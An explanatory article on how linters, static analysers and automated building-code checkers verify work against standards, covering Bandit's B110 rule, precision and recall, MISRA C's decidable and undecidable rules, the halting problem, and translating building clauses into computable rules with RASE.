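# Linters, compliance checkers and automated building-code checking as ways to verify that work meets a standard

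## What linters and compliance checkers do

A standard is a written set of requirements that people expect a piece of work to meet. Building codes are standards, and so are the coding guidelines that companies and public bodies issue to programmers. Each clause of a standard sets out one requirement for human readers. The New Zealand Building Code has 35 technical clauses, on matters such as fire safety, moisture and access. A rule is a clause, or part of one, in a form that a program can check. A compliance checker is any program that compares a piece of work with the rules of a standard. The most familiar compliance checkers are linters, which read source code and report breaches of style or simple correctness rules. Linters are the simplest static analysers, which are programs that examine code without running it to work out what it could do.

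Traditionally, people check work against a standard by eye. An architect checks a design against the building code, and the authority that grants consent checks it again. Dimyadi and Amor (2013), in *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, list further checks during construction, use and demolition, and call the manual process "laborious, costly, and error prone". Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) point out that manual checking also depends on how experts interpret both the regulations and the design, so two competent checkers can disagree about either. In the United Kingdom, designers and officials worked by hand through a complex and frequently changing set of regulations, which led to ambiguity, inconsistent assessments and delay, according to Greenwood, Lockley and colleagues in *Automated compliance checking using building information models*. Programmers also check work manually through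 code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it is added to the product.

Turning part of a standard into a program makes checking faster and easier to repeat. A linter checks an ordinary file in seconds or less, and repeat runs take almost no effort, so a team can run it on every change. It also gives the same result for the same file every time. The person who writes a rule interprets the clause once, and everyone who runs the checker gets that interpretation. BCA's *Technological Enablers*, a page from Singapore's building authority, lists more consistent interpretation of the code as one aim of the country's automated checker. The drawback is that any mistake in the interpretation also reaches everyone who uses the checker.

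### One check from start to finish

A running program signals an error by raising an exception, and other parts of the program can catch the exception and respond. In its secure coding guide for Python, OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has a clause about that response. Code that catches an exception must make sure the program carries on only in a way that somebody has specified, either by recovering from the problem or by passing an exception on to code that can deal with it. Here are five lines that do neither:

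```python
def save(record):
    try:
        database.write(record)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

If the write fails, Python's do-nothing instruction, `pass`, discards the error. The function finishes as though the record had been stored.

Bandit, an open-source linter that looks for security problems in Python code, has a rule for this pattern under the name B110. Bandit starts by parsing the text into a syntax tree, a nested description of the program in which every statement is a node and the statements inside it hang below. With the node names from Python's *ast* documentation, and some detail left out, the tree for `save` looks like this:

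```
FunctionDef: save
  Try
    body:      Expr (call to database.write)
    handlers:  ExceptHandler (type: Exception)
                 body:  Pass
```

Spacing and comments do not appear in the tree, so differences in layout cannot affect the result. The linter now walks down the tree and, at each node, runs the rules that apply to that type of node. (ESLint's *Custom Rules* documents the same arrangement for JavaScript, where a rule is a set of functions that the linter calls as it visits nodes.) The rule itself is short. In the source code of OpenStack's *B110*, the check looks at every `ExceptHandler` node and counts the statements in its body. If there is exactly one, and it is a `Pass` node, the rule returns an issue with low severity and high confidence. Under the default settings it leaves out any handler that names an exception type other than the general `Exception`. For `save`,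 the output comes down to this:

```
save.py:4  B110  Try, Except, Pass detected.  Severity: Low  Confidence: High
```

This line is a warning, a checker's report that the work breaks, or may break, a rule at a given place. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a warning by its file, line and kind, and puts the number of kinds in Pylint, a popular Python linter, at about 450. A report with no open warnings is called clean. Programmers can silence a warning with a special comment, called a suppression.

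Even for a five-line function like `save`, a linter's report depends heavily on which rules someone has switched on. To detect breaches of its clause automatically, OpenSSF's guide lists one rule from each of three linters, Ruff, Pylint and flake8. All three rules flag an `except:` that names no exception type. `save` names one, so none of them flags it, although it plainly breaks the clause.

A building-code checker works on a building information model (BIM), a digital description of a building as objects with properties and relations. Programs exchange these models in an open file format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). To check door widths, the checker reads the width of each door in the model and prints a warning for every door narrower than the building code's minimum.

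### Four outcomes, and two ways to score them

A checker can flag work that meets the standard or miss work that doesn't. For example, a rule might forbid a handler from silently discarding an exception, except while the program is releasing something it has finished with. The exemption comes from OpenSSF's guide, which allows a program to ignore errors when it closes a file or a network connection, provided that nothing later depends on them. Bandit looks only for handlers that contain a lone `pass`. Comparing what Bandit reports with what the rule forbids gives four outcomes.

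| | The code breaks the rule | The code keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | True positive: the `save` function | False positive: a lone `pass` for errors in closing a file that the program no longer needs |
| **No warning** | False negative: a lone `pass` after `except ZeroDivisionError` | True negative: a handler that records the error and raises it again |

The false negative comes from Bandit's own tests. In the copy of *try_except_pass.py* that the Linux distribution Debian ships, one example has a lone `pass` after `except ZeroDivisionError`, under the comment "bad". With default settings, B110 does not report it because the handler names a specific type of exception. A user can turn on an option that includes such handlers, but this adds warnings in the rare places where ignoring one particular error is right. OpenStack's documentation notes that those places typically do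 name a specific type.

Two ratios describe this trade-off. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of breaches that the checker reports:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose some code contains 40 breaches of a rule, and a checker prints 50 warnings, of which 30 are correct. Precision is 30/50, or 60%, and recall is 30/40, or 75%. Once the programmers fix the 30 breaches the checker found and dismiss the 20 false alarms, the report is clean, but ten breaches are still in the code.

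Anyone can work out a checker's precision by going through its warnings. Recall is harder to establish because someone has to use other means to find the breaches the checker missed. Recall matters more to a person with a clean report, which contains no warnings that could be wrong. Running the checker again will not find the missed breaches, because a rule that leaves out handlers with specific exception types does so on every run. The breaches that remain undetected therefore tend to be of the same few kinds.

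### Lint and the first computable building codes

The word "linter" comes from Lint, a program that Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s to examine C code. C compilers of the time turned programs into executable files quickly, partly because they did little checking between files. *Lint, a C Program Checker* (Johnson, 1978) presented Lint as a slower and more global look at the same code. Johnson built the first part of Lint from the Portable C Compiler. He kept the code that parses text and builds expression trees, and replaced the code that generates machine code with code that writes a plain text file. The file had a line for each use of a name that several files might share, giving its type, context, source file and line number. A second, much smaller program compared the lines and reported any inconsistencies.

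Johnson acknowledged that "many of the facts which lint needs may be impossible to discover". Determining whether a program ever calls the function `exit`, for example, is equivalent to solving the halting problem, which no program can do in every case. Lint therefore relied on assumptions, such as that any function mentioned in the code could run. Because it could not recognise functions that never return, it missed some unreachable code and reported missing return values in functions that were correct. The check for missing return values found some potentially serious bugs, but it also produced a substantial part of Lint's noise.

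Johnson also cared about precision, though he didn't use that term. He wrote that messages about possible bugs are easy to generate but acceptable only in proportion to the real bugs they uncover, and that when they uncover too few, users stop believing them and the important messages get lost. He chose Lint's defaults accordingly. For example, yacc and lex, which generate C code, could leave hundreds of unreachable `break` statements in a program. These did little harm and users could seldom do anything about them, so Lint did not report them by default. Johnson gave up some recall to keep the rest of the output worth reading.

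Computable building codes are older than Lint. Dimyadi and Amor trace them to 1969, when researchers put the American Institute of Steel Construction's specification into decision tables. A decision table lists the conditions a clause depends on and the formula or action that applies to each combination of answers. The format suited the specification, which already read like a procedure, and engineers designed steel structures with the tables for at least 15 years. In 1984 the US National Bureau of Standards produced SASE, a system for creating and maintaining such tables. Expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, came next. New Zealand researchers built one in 1987 to check designs against a draft fire code, and an Australian one, BCAider, was on the market from 1991 until 2005.

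Singapore brought automated code checking into government in 1995 with BP-Expert, a system that checked two-dimensional plans. Such plans are hard for a program to check. Greenwood and colleagues explain that a door in one is just a few lines and arcs, so widening it means lengthening a line. The file doesn't record a door with a width. The successor, e-PlanCheck, read building objects in the IFC format instead. Greenwood and colleagues date the change to 2000, while Dimyadi and Amor date it to 2002. Around 2010, Greenwood and colleagues still described e-PlanCheck as the only such system in operation.

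Progress since then has been slow. Singapore is now building another checker for its current submission portal. According to CORENET X's *About Submission Portal*, it so far checks only the quality of the submitted model, with checks of regulatory compliance to follow. The quality check looks for problems such as missing mandatory properties, according to CORENET X's *Model Checker*. Rules about the building itself, such as those on headroom, belong to the later stage. Some of the gap between the two fields comes from the input. Source code is already in a formal language because a compiler has to read it, but somebody has to describe a building as objects, completely and in the right terms, before a program can check it.

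### Why agents make cheap checks matter more

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as an editor and a linter. A coding agent can write a function, run the linter, read the warnings and edit the function again, very quickly and with nobody watching. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product in which agents wrote every line. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. A commentary on the project, also titled *Harness Engineering*, puts the total at over a million lines, an average of more than 6,000 a day.

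Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents have reversed this. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that each developer now submits at least 25% more changes for review than before the AI tools arrived, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Better data may come from two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who have studied the activity of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, takes their results as support for the view that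 code now arrives faster than developers can read it.

One response is to have agents read the code too. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, while only 14% reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Linters are attractive because checking ten times as much code takes a little more computer time and no more human attention. The agent that wrote the code also can't influence how a linter's rules work, as long as it can't edit them. The OpenAI team used its own linters, alongside AI-based checks, to keep its million lines of code well structured.

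Suppose an agent wrote `save` and receives the B110 warning. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)*, the documentation for the same rule in Ruff, recommends logging the exception, so the agent replaces `pass` with a line that writes the error to a log. The next report is clean. This is a true negative in the table above, because the handler no longer discards the error silently. But when the database fails, the record is still lost, and the code that called `save` continues as if the record had been stored. OpenSSF's clause is meant to rule out this kind of unspecified behaviour. Work can therefore earn a clean report honestly and still defeat the purpose of the standard.

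## Sorting the rules of a coding standard by what a tool can decide

A clean report covers only the clauses the checker could check, so anyone relying on it needs to know which clauses those are. MISRA C, a set of guidelines for writing C software for cars and other critical systems, has labels that help identify them. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, it began when Ford and Land Rover noticed they were separately writing guidelines for C in cars. The first edition came out in 1998 and the current one, MISRA C:2025, in March 2025. Code from AI tools has to meet the same guidelines as handwritten code, according to *Axivion MISRA Checker*, Qt's product page for a tool that checks code against MISRA C.

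C needs guidelines because it lets programmers make serious mistakes. If a program reads a variable before storing anything in it, or writes past the end of an array, the language definition does not define the result. Programmers call this undefined behaviour. The program may crash, or it may carry on with a wrong value. MISRA C restricts programmers to a safer part of the language.

### How MISRA labels its guidelines

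MISRA calls each clause a guideline and labels it a rule or a directive. Whether code complies with a rule depends on the source code alone. Rule 16.4, for example, requires a default label in every `switch` statement, which chooses between branches according to a value. Compliance with a directive also depends on something outside the code. Directive 3.1 requires programmers to be able to trace all code to documented requirements, so checking it means reading the requirements too. MISRA's guide to claiming compliance (2020) says that tools may help with directives, but different tools will sometimes give different results about what counts as a breach.

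It isn't always obvious whether a guideline should be a rule or a directive. Rule 22.3 forbids a program from having the same file open for reading and writing at the same time on different streams. But two file names can refer to the same file, and the source code doesn't show when they do. In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) argue that this guideline should probably be a directive. They said the same of the rule on language extensions, which MISRA C:2025 lists as a directive.

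Each rule also has a scope. A C program usually has many source files, which the compiler translates one at a time. A tool can also check Rule 16.4 one file at a time, so the rule's scope is "Single Translation Unit", meaning one source file together with the files it includes. Rule 8.6 says that a name shared between files must have exactly one definition. If two files both define a function called `reset`, only a tool that reads both can find the breach, so the scope of Rule 8.6 is "System". GrammaTech's *The Minefields of MISRA Coverage* warns that people routinely give tools the wrong set of files, which leads to both false positives and false negatives. It recommends taking the set from the build system, the software that assembles the finished program.

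Finally, MISRA labels each rule as decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if a tool can always determine correctly whether code complies. Rule 15.1, which advises against `goto` statements, is decidable because a tool can find every `goto` by reading the code. Rule 9.1 says that a program must not read a local variable before setting it. No tool can check this correctly for every program, so the rule is undecidable. Bagnara and colleagues' rule of thumb is that guidelines that depend on types, names or syntax are decidable, while those that depend on the values of variables, or on whether the program ever reaches a certain line, almost certainly aren't.

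### From syntax trees to data flow

To check Rule 16.4, a tool can use the same method that Bandit used on the `save` function. It looks for a default label inside every `switch` node of the syntax tree. Pattern matching of this kind, sometimes with information about names and types added, is enough for many decidable rules. It does not work well for Rule 9.1:

```c
int fee(int express)
{
    int x;
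    if (express) {
        x = 10;
    }
    return x;
}
```

If `express` is zero, the program skips the assignment to `x` and returns whatever was in memory. A simple pattern match would miss this because the tree contains an assignment to `x` above the line that reads it. To find the error, a tool has to consider both routes through the function.

Clang's *Data flow analysis*, part of the documentation of a widely used C compiler, describes data-flow analysis as a technique for proving facts about all paths through a program. The slides for the University of Toronto's *CSC410* (2023) show the main steps. The tool first parses the code into a tree, then builds a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and arrows from it to every statement that could run next. Each node has a transfer function, which describes how that statement changes the facts the tool has recorded. The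 tool applies these functions along the arrows until the facts stop changing.

For `fee`, the tool can keep a set of the values that `x` may hold, with "unset" as one of them:

| Point in the program | Possible values of `x` |
|---|---|
| After `int x;` | unset |
| After `x = 10;` | 10 |
| On the arrow that skips the assignment | unset |
| At `return x;`, where the two routes meet | unset or 10 |

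"Unset" is still in the set when the program reads `x`, so the tool prints a warning.

Loops take more work because an arrow leads back to an earlier node. If the `if` in `fee` were a `while`, the tool would start with only "unset" at the top of the loop, then add 10 after following the arrow back from the loop's body. Another pass would add nothing, so the tool could stop at this stable result, the fixed point. In a loop that adds 1 to `x` each time, every pass would produce a new value, and the tool would have to replace the growing set with something broader, such as "any integer".

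These simplifications keep the analysis manageable but cause false positives. Suppose the end of `fee` looked like this instead:

```c
    if (express) {
        return x;
    }
    return 0;
```

The function now reads `x` only when `express` is non-zero, and in that case it has already set `x` to 10. The basic analysis still prints a warning because it merges the two routes after the first `if` and does not record which value of `x` goes with which value of `express`. A more precise tool analyses each route separately, but the number of routes can double with every `if`, so 20 in a row can produce over a million. MISRA reports that analysis tools take anything from seconds to days, and that the faster ones are generally more likely to give false positives.

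### When the answer is in another file

MISRA illustrates the difficulty of Rule 9.1 with a function much like this one:

```c
void fill(int *p);

int reading(void)
{
    int x;
    fill(&x);
    return x;
}
```

`reading` passes the address of `x` to `fill`, which can use it to store a value there. Whether it does depends on the body of `fill`, which may be in another file. Here are three possible bodies:

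| Body of `fill` | Does `reading` break Rule 9.1? |
|---|---|
| `*p = 0;` | No, because `fill` always sets `x` |
| `log_call();` | Yes, because `fill` never sets `x` |
| `if (sensor_ready()) { *p = read_sensor(); }` | Yes, if `sensor_ready` can ever return zero |

A tool that reads only the first file can't distinguish between these cases. With both files, it can add an arrow from the call to the start of `fill` and another from the end of `fill` back to `reading`. That settles the first two cases. For the third, the tool also has to analyse `sensor_ready`. If that function checks the sensor and returns the result, it can presumably return zero, and `reading` breaks the rule. But if it loops until the sensor responds and then returns 1, `reading` never uses an unset `x`. The tool would have to work out which values can come out of the loop, and `sensor_ready` may call other functions.

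### Why no tool can always be right

More computing power would help with many programs, but no tool could get every program right. The reason is the halting problem, which Johnson had already run into with Lint. Bagnara and colleagues explain it for C programmers. Suppose someone has written a function `halts(P, I)` that always correctly determines whether program P finishes when it runs on input I. Another programmer could then use it to write this program, shown here in outline:

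```
contrary(P):
    while halts(P, P):
        do nothing
    stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own source code, it loops forever if `halts` returns "yes, it finishes" and stops at once if `halts` returns "no". Either answer is wrong, so nobody can write `halts`.

The same limit applies to Rule 9.1, because a perfect checker for the rule could do the job of `halts`. Take any program P and write its input into its code. Give all of P's variables starting values, so that P can't break Rule 9.1 by itself, and turn it into a function called by this program:

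```c
int main(void)
{
    int x;
    run_P();
    return x;
}
```

The program reads the unset `x` only if P finishes. A perfect checker would therefore report a breach exactly when P finishes, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Rule 9.1 cannot have a perfect checker. Bagnara and colleagues use this construction for division by zero and point out that it also works for buffer overflows and other run-time errors.

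Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes the result. All non-trivial semantic questions about programs in a universal programming language are undecidable (RWTH Aachen, *Static Program Analysis*, 2014). "Semantic" means the question concerns what a program does, and "non-trivial" means the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem doesn't apply to Rule 15.1 because that rule concerns how the programmer wrote the code. The theorem also doesn't rule out a tool that gives the right answer for a particular program, or even for most of the programs people actually write.

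### Missed breaches or false alarms

A tool checking an undecidable rule needs a third answer, which MISRA calls "Possibly". According to Bagnara and colleagues, several tools have only "yes" and "no", so in uncertain cases they either report nothing, which leads to false negatives, or print a warning, which leads to false positives. Some tools do both.

A sound analysis warns whenever a breach is possible. Simon Fraser University's *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* describes such analyses as guaranteed to find the breaches but liable to raise false alarms. The opposite approach reports only definite breaches and misses some of the others. Bagnara and colleagues consider tools that miss breaches (false negatives) unsuitable for safety- or security-related work. They accept false positives, although a tool with too many isn't very effective. In the marketing document *Compliance matrices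 for Astrée and RuleChecker*, AbsInt promises that its analyser Astrée gives no false negatives on rules about program behaviour.

If a sound analyser reports no violations of Rule 9.1, the program follows the rule, assuming that the analyser works correctly and has the right settings. But if a tool leaves out cases it can't decide, an empty report might just mean that the code was too complicated for it to analyse.

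Programmers can make code easier to analyse. In `reading`, they could replace `int x;` with `int x = 0;`. `x` then has a value from the start, so what `fill` does no longer matters for Rule 9.1. A team could adopt a stricter rule that every local variable must get a value where it is declared. That rule is decidable, and a tool can check it by pattern matching. MISRA also says that conservative coding can remove the uncertainty about a particular program even when the rule is undecidable.

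Bagnara and colleagues looked for such substitutes in an earlier edition, MISRA C:2012 with its first two amendments, and listed stricter versions for 25 of its 37 undecidable rules. For 13 of the 25, they rated at least one version as something programmers could follow with no more than some care and rewriting. Rule 22.5, for example, forbids a program to look directly inside the object that represents an open file. The rule is undecidable only because a breach doesn't count if the program can never reach it, so a tool could instead warn about every case, reachable or not. Other substitutes are harder to follow, such as those for Rule 17.2, which bans functions that call themselves, even indirectly. The substitutes either ban function pointers, which let a program choose at run time which function to call, or limit how programmers can use them.

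GCC and Clang, two major C compilers, can now add starting values automatically with at most a negligible slowdown, according to Bagnara and colleagues. The larger problem is that the starting value may be meaningless. With `int x = 0;`, `reading` returns 0 when the sensor isn't ready, and the calling code can't distinguish this from a real measurement of zero. This removes the undefined behaviour that Rule 9.1 is meant to prevent, but the program can still act on a false reading. The zero also removes the warning that could have led someone to notice the missing case. A better repair would be for `fill` to report whether it succeeded and for `reading` to handle a failure.

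### What "100% supported" means

In the table of guidelines in AdaCore's *MISRA C*, part of the manual for the analyser CodeSonar, MISRA C:2025 breaks down like this:

| Type of guideline | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable rules | 150 | 67% |
| Undecidable rules | 51 | 23% |
| Directives | 22 | 10% |
| Total | 223 | 100% |

The total of 223 includes Rule 15.5, which the 2025 edition switches off by default. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* gives the same total, while some other vendors give 224 or 225.

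Three quarters of the rules are decidable, but many of the most important ones aren't. MISRA never permits a breach of its 22 mandatory guidelines, and 16 of these are undecidable rules. They include Rule 9.1 and Rule 21.17, which forbids string functions from reading or writing outside the memory they are meant to use. Rod (2022) wrote on a mailing list that all the really important MISRA rules seem to be both undecidable and system-wide. Rod worried especially about Rule 1.3, which bans undefined behaviour in general, because a single missed case can undermine everything else.

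No tool can find every breach of 51 undecidable rules without false alarms, so when vendors advertise complete coverage, "coverage" has to mean something weaker. Perforce's *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) promises "100% coverage" from one of its tools. MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* states that the tool supports 51 out of 51 undecidable rules but shows a subset of all possible issues, so "supported" means that the tool looks for some breaches of each rule. HCL Software's *Code review MISRA 2023 rules* describes any undecidable rule that its tool checks as "partially covered".

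A vendor's table can have a "yes" next to Rule 1.3 even if the tool detects only a handful of the kinds of undefined behaviour the rule covers. GrammaTech counts 230 kinds in the C standards that MISRA C:2012 covers, and Rule 1.3 is the only MISRA rule that deals with 65 of them. It estimates that the rule covers perhaps half of the truly unpleasant failures in C programs. GrammaTech had a reason to stress the point, because it was selling CodeSonar as better than simpler tools at finding these errors, but its advice to try a tool on one's own code and look at the results is still sensible.

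Decidable rules can also go unchecked. SciTools lists two decidable rules as unsupported by its tool: Rule 12.1, on making the order of operations explicit, and Rule 12.4, on arithmetic with constants. The label "decidable" describes what a correct tool could do, so a buyer still has to find out which rules a particular tool checks.

### The guideline enforcement plan

MISRA requires a project to write all this down in a guideline enforcement plan, a table that lists every guideline and how the project will check it. The supplier, who produces the code, gives the plan to the acquirer, who commissions it, so that the acquirer can judge whether the checks are good enough. Supporting records give each tool's version, settings and options, along with evidence that it can detect the breaches assigned to it. Part of a plan might look like this, with invented message numbers:

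| Guideline | Compiler | Analyser | Other procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3.1: code traceable to requirements | | | Reviewer matches each function to a requirement |
| Rule 2.1: no unreachable code | | Message 112 | System tests run every statement |
| Rule 9.1: no reading of unset variables | | Message 204 | Reviewer examines uncertain cases |
| Rule 16.4: default label in every `switch` | | Message 310 | |
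| Rule 17.3: no undeclared functions | Error | | |

The entry for Rule 2.1 uses tests because they can settle a question that static analysis can't. Bagnara and colleagues explain that if tests of the whole system run every statement, there is clearly no unreachable code. They also found that nobody can fully check Rule 2.2, which bans operations that run but whose removal would not change the program's behaviour. Proving that a program has none would require comparing it, on every possible input, with every version that has some operations removed. Bagnara and colleagues expect users either to claim compliance without realising that they can't show it, or to record a deviation, MISRA's term for an approved exception.

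An entry that combines a tool with a reviewer needs to say clearly how to handle warnings. When the tool warns of a possible breach, MISRA prefers a record explaining why the code complies, unless changing the code is easier. A suitably qualified person must approve the record. The reviewer may also have to check code that the tool didn't flag. For example, if the tool can miss breaches of Rule 9.1, someone could check each place where the code passes the address of an unset variable to another function.

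Now suppose a standard has 100 guidelines. According to the enforcement plan, a tool can settle 60 of them alone, 25 need both a tool and a reviewer, and 15 need a reviewer alone. The tool runs and finds nothing:

| How the plan checks the guidelines | Number | Settled by a clean tool report | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 60 | 60 | None |
| Tool and reviewer | 25 | 0 | Look for breaches the tool may have missed |
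| Reviewer alone | 15 | 0 | Carry out the whole check |
| Total | 100 | 60 | Review 40 guidelines |

The tool's output settles compliance with 60% of the guidelines, but a status page based on it could truthfully show no warnings for 85 guidelines. Someone who hadn't read the plan might then take the standard to be 85% or even 100% met. In a standard like MISRA C, the 40 unsettled guidelines would probably include some of the most important, such as those on undefined behaviour.

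A better tool or simpler code would let the supplier settle more than 60 guidelines automatically. For example, it could switch to an analyser that never misses a breach of ten of the 25 shared guidelines, and have its programmers rewrite any code that the analyser flags as a possible breach. A clean report would then settle those ten as well, bringing the total to 70 and leaving 30 for the reviewers.

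## Turning a written clause into a computable rule

Building codes, unlike MISRA's guidelines, have no labels to show what a tool can do with them. Regulators write the codes in prose for architects and officials, so before a program can check a clause, someone has to work out which objects it covers, what it requires of them and when they are exempt. In Singapore's CORENET project, this interpretation took up to 30% of the time needed to set up a check, according to *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings* (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2023).

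### Marking up a ramp clause

RASE reduces much of this work to highlighting phrases. Hjelseth and Nisbet (2011), in *Capturing Normative Constraints by Use of the Semantic Mark-up RASE Methodology*, demonstrate it on a Norwegian accessibility standard. One clause says that an access route for pedestrians or wheelchair users must not be steeper than 1:20, a rise of 1 m over 20 m. Over distances of less than 3 m it may be steeper, up to 1:12. The reader gives each phrase one of four marks:

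| Mark | What it does | In the ramp clause |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | States what must be true, usually after "shall" or "must" | No steeper than 1:20 |
| Applicability (A) | Narrows the scope | Access route |
| Selection (S) | Lists alternative subjects | Pedestrians, wheelchair users |
| Exception (E) | Exempts some cases, like "unless" | Shorter than 3 m and no steeper than 1:12 |

Each phrase then becomes a small test with an object, a property, a comparison and a target value. For example, "not steeper than 1:20" becomes a test of a ramp's slope. Ideally, the objects and properties come from a fixed dictionary, so that different rules use the same names for the same things.

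Shih, Sher and Giggins, in *Assessment of the Building Code of Australia*, give the formula that combines the marks:

```
check = R or (not A) or (not S) or E
```

An object passes if it meets the requirement, if the clause doesn't apply to it, or if the exception covers it. A design complies with the whole regulation if it passes every check. For the ramp clause, the formula becomes:

```
pass = slope no steeper than 1:20
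       or not an access route
       or not (for pedestrians or for wheelchair users)
       or (length under 3 m and slope no steeper than 1:12)
```

The same rule can also take the form "if the clause applies, then the requirement holds". Donkers and Petrova (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic AI Pipeline for Generating SHACL-Based Digital Building Regulations*, point out that the exception can then go on either side of the "then":

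```
if (A and not E) then R
if A then (R or E)
```

The two versions are logically equivalent, so they pass and fail the same ramps, but a checker's report may look different. With the first version, a program can skip short ramps as out of scope, while with the second it checks and passes them. Donkers and Petrova use the second because it is closer to how Dutch regulations state exceptions.

### Losing the exception

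The exception is the easiest part of the ramp clause to get wrong. The table below compares the correct rule with three faulty versions. The first leaves out the exception. The second exempts every ramp under 3 m without applying the 1:12 limit. The third reuses the general formula inside the exception, which then reads "not under 3 m, or no steeper than 1:12". All four ramps in the table are access routes for wheelchair users.

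| Ramp | Correct rule | No exception | No 1:12 limit | Formula reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m long at 1:25 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 m long at 1:15 | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 2 m long at 1:8 | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| 10 m long at 1:8 | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

Leaving out the exception produces a false positive, which a designer will probably notice and dispute. The other two mistakes produce false negatives, which trigger no warning. The third is the worst, because every ramp of 3 m or more passes, however steep. This mistake is also easy to make, because the exception contains its own applicability phrase ("distances of less than 3 metres"). Hjelseth and Nisbet avoid it by joining the two parts of the exception with "and".

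Hjelseth and Nisbet check their work by turning the finished logic back into prose and comparing it with the original, which only helps if someone reads the result closely. Another of their examples is a Dubai regulation that sets minimum room sizes, such as 12 m² for a shop, but allows some service rooms, such as guard rooms, to be as small as 6.5 m² if they are at least 2.1 m across. In the regenerated prose, the exception covers any room that is the right kind of service room *or* meets the smaller minimums. Read literally, that would pass a guard room of any size and a 7 m² shop. Hjelseth and Nisbet describe the prose as correct but not particularly easy to read.

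Limits can also shift slightly when a clause is translated into a rule. The Norwegian standard requires a clear width of at least 1.8 m, but Hjelseth and Nisbet's table of tests requires "more than" 1.800 m. A path exactly 1.8 m wide would meet the standard but fail the rule. This could happen often, because designers have good reason to build to the minimum.

A wrong mark can do even more damage. In *Code compliance checking of railway designs by integrating BIM, BPMN and DMN*, Häußler, Esser and Borrmann mark up a German railway guideline that sets the radius of a curve by a formula based on speed and track tilt, and caps it at 25,000 m. They mark the cap as an exception, although it is a second requirement. In the RASE formula, every curve with a radius of up to 25,000 m would then pass, whatever the speed of the trains. They used the marks only as an aid to drawing a flowchart, so the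 mistake may not have affected their check.

Testing can catch these mistakes. Donkers and Petrova build two small data models for each rule, one that should pass and one that should fail. A rule with an exception needs more than two models. The four ramps in the table would expose all three faulty versions, and a fifth at exactly 1:20 would test the limit.

### Clauses that resist translation

The ramp clause is fairly easy to translate because it is full of numbers. Clauses with words like "adequate" or "reasonable" are harder. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words in legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but competent readers can disagree about others. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car.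 Hart saw some value in this openness, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and an open term lets somebody decide the hard ones later with the facts in view.

In *Computerising the New Zealand Building Code for Automated Compliance Audit*, Dimyadi, Fernando and colleagues (2020) found open terms even in documents meant to give step-by-step instructions. Some clauses state a minimum and then add "where practicable". A program can compare a dimension with the minimum, but it can't determine whether meeting the minimum was practicable on a particular site. This differs from the undecidability of some MISRA rules, because even unlimited computing power would not supply the missing judgement.

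Other clauses state a goal and leave the method open. The whole New Zealand Building Code is written this way. It sets out how a building must perform but not how to achieve that. Zhang and colleagues report that some researchers consider such clauses beyond automation, while others think whether they can be automated depends on what evidence the authority will accept. If an authority accepts a simulation showing that everyone can leave a building before smoke fills the corridors, a program could confirm that the applicant has submitted one and that everyone in it gets out in time. An engineer would still have to judge whether the simulation's assumptions suit the building.

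Many clauses also depend on text elsewhere. *CODE-ACCORD* (Hettiarachchi, Dridi and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,459 sentences that state rules in the building regulations of England and Finland. Only 1,246, or 28%, were self-contained. The rest relied on another sentence, section or document, or used a concept that was incomplete or ambiguous. In New Zealand, Dimyadi and colleagues found references to out-of-date standards, and official solutions for different clauses of the code that contradicted each other. Even ordinary words caused trouble. For example, "under" describes a different relationship between two beams than between a drain and a building.

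Alnuzha and Bloch (2025) distinguish deliberate ambiguity, as in performance goals, from accidental ambiguity, such as vague wording or missing information. Regulators can fix accidental ambiguity by redrafting the clause. But if a programmer replaces a deliberately open term with a fixed number, the checker applies a different rule from the one the regulator wrote.

### Proxies, questions and manual review

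There are three main ways to deal with a clause that is hard to translate into a rule. The first is to substitute something measurable. Hjelseth and Nisbet give the example of US courthouse guidance, under which jury and witness rooms should be "near" the courtroom. They suggest that the client and the designer may need to agree on what this means. If the two agreed on a maximum walking distance of 30 m, a program could check the clause. But distance is only a proxy for the purpose, which is presumably to let people reach the courtroom quickly and easily. A 28 m route with two locked doors and a crowded staircase would pass, while a clear 32 m corridor would fail. Designers who know the limit can also aim for it and stop thinking about the purpose.

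Hjelseth and Nisbet are clear that a substitution like this changes the source text. A pass shows only that the design meets the rewritten clause, so the project should record the original wording, the proxy and who agreed to it.

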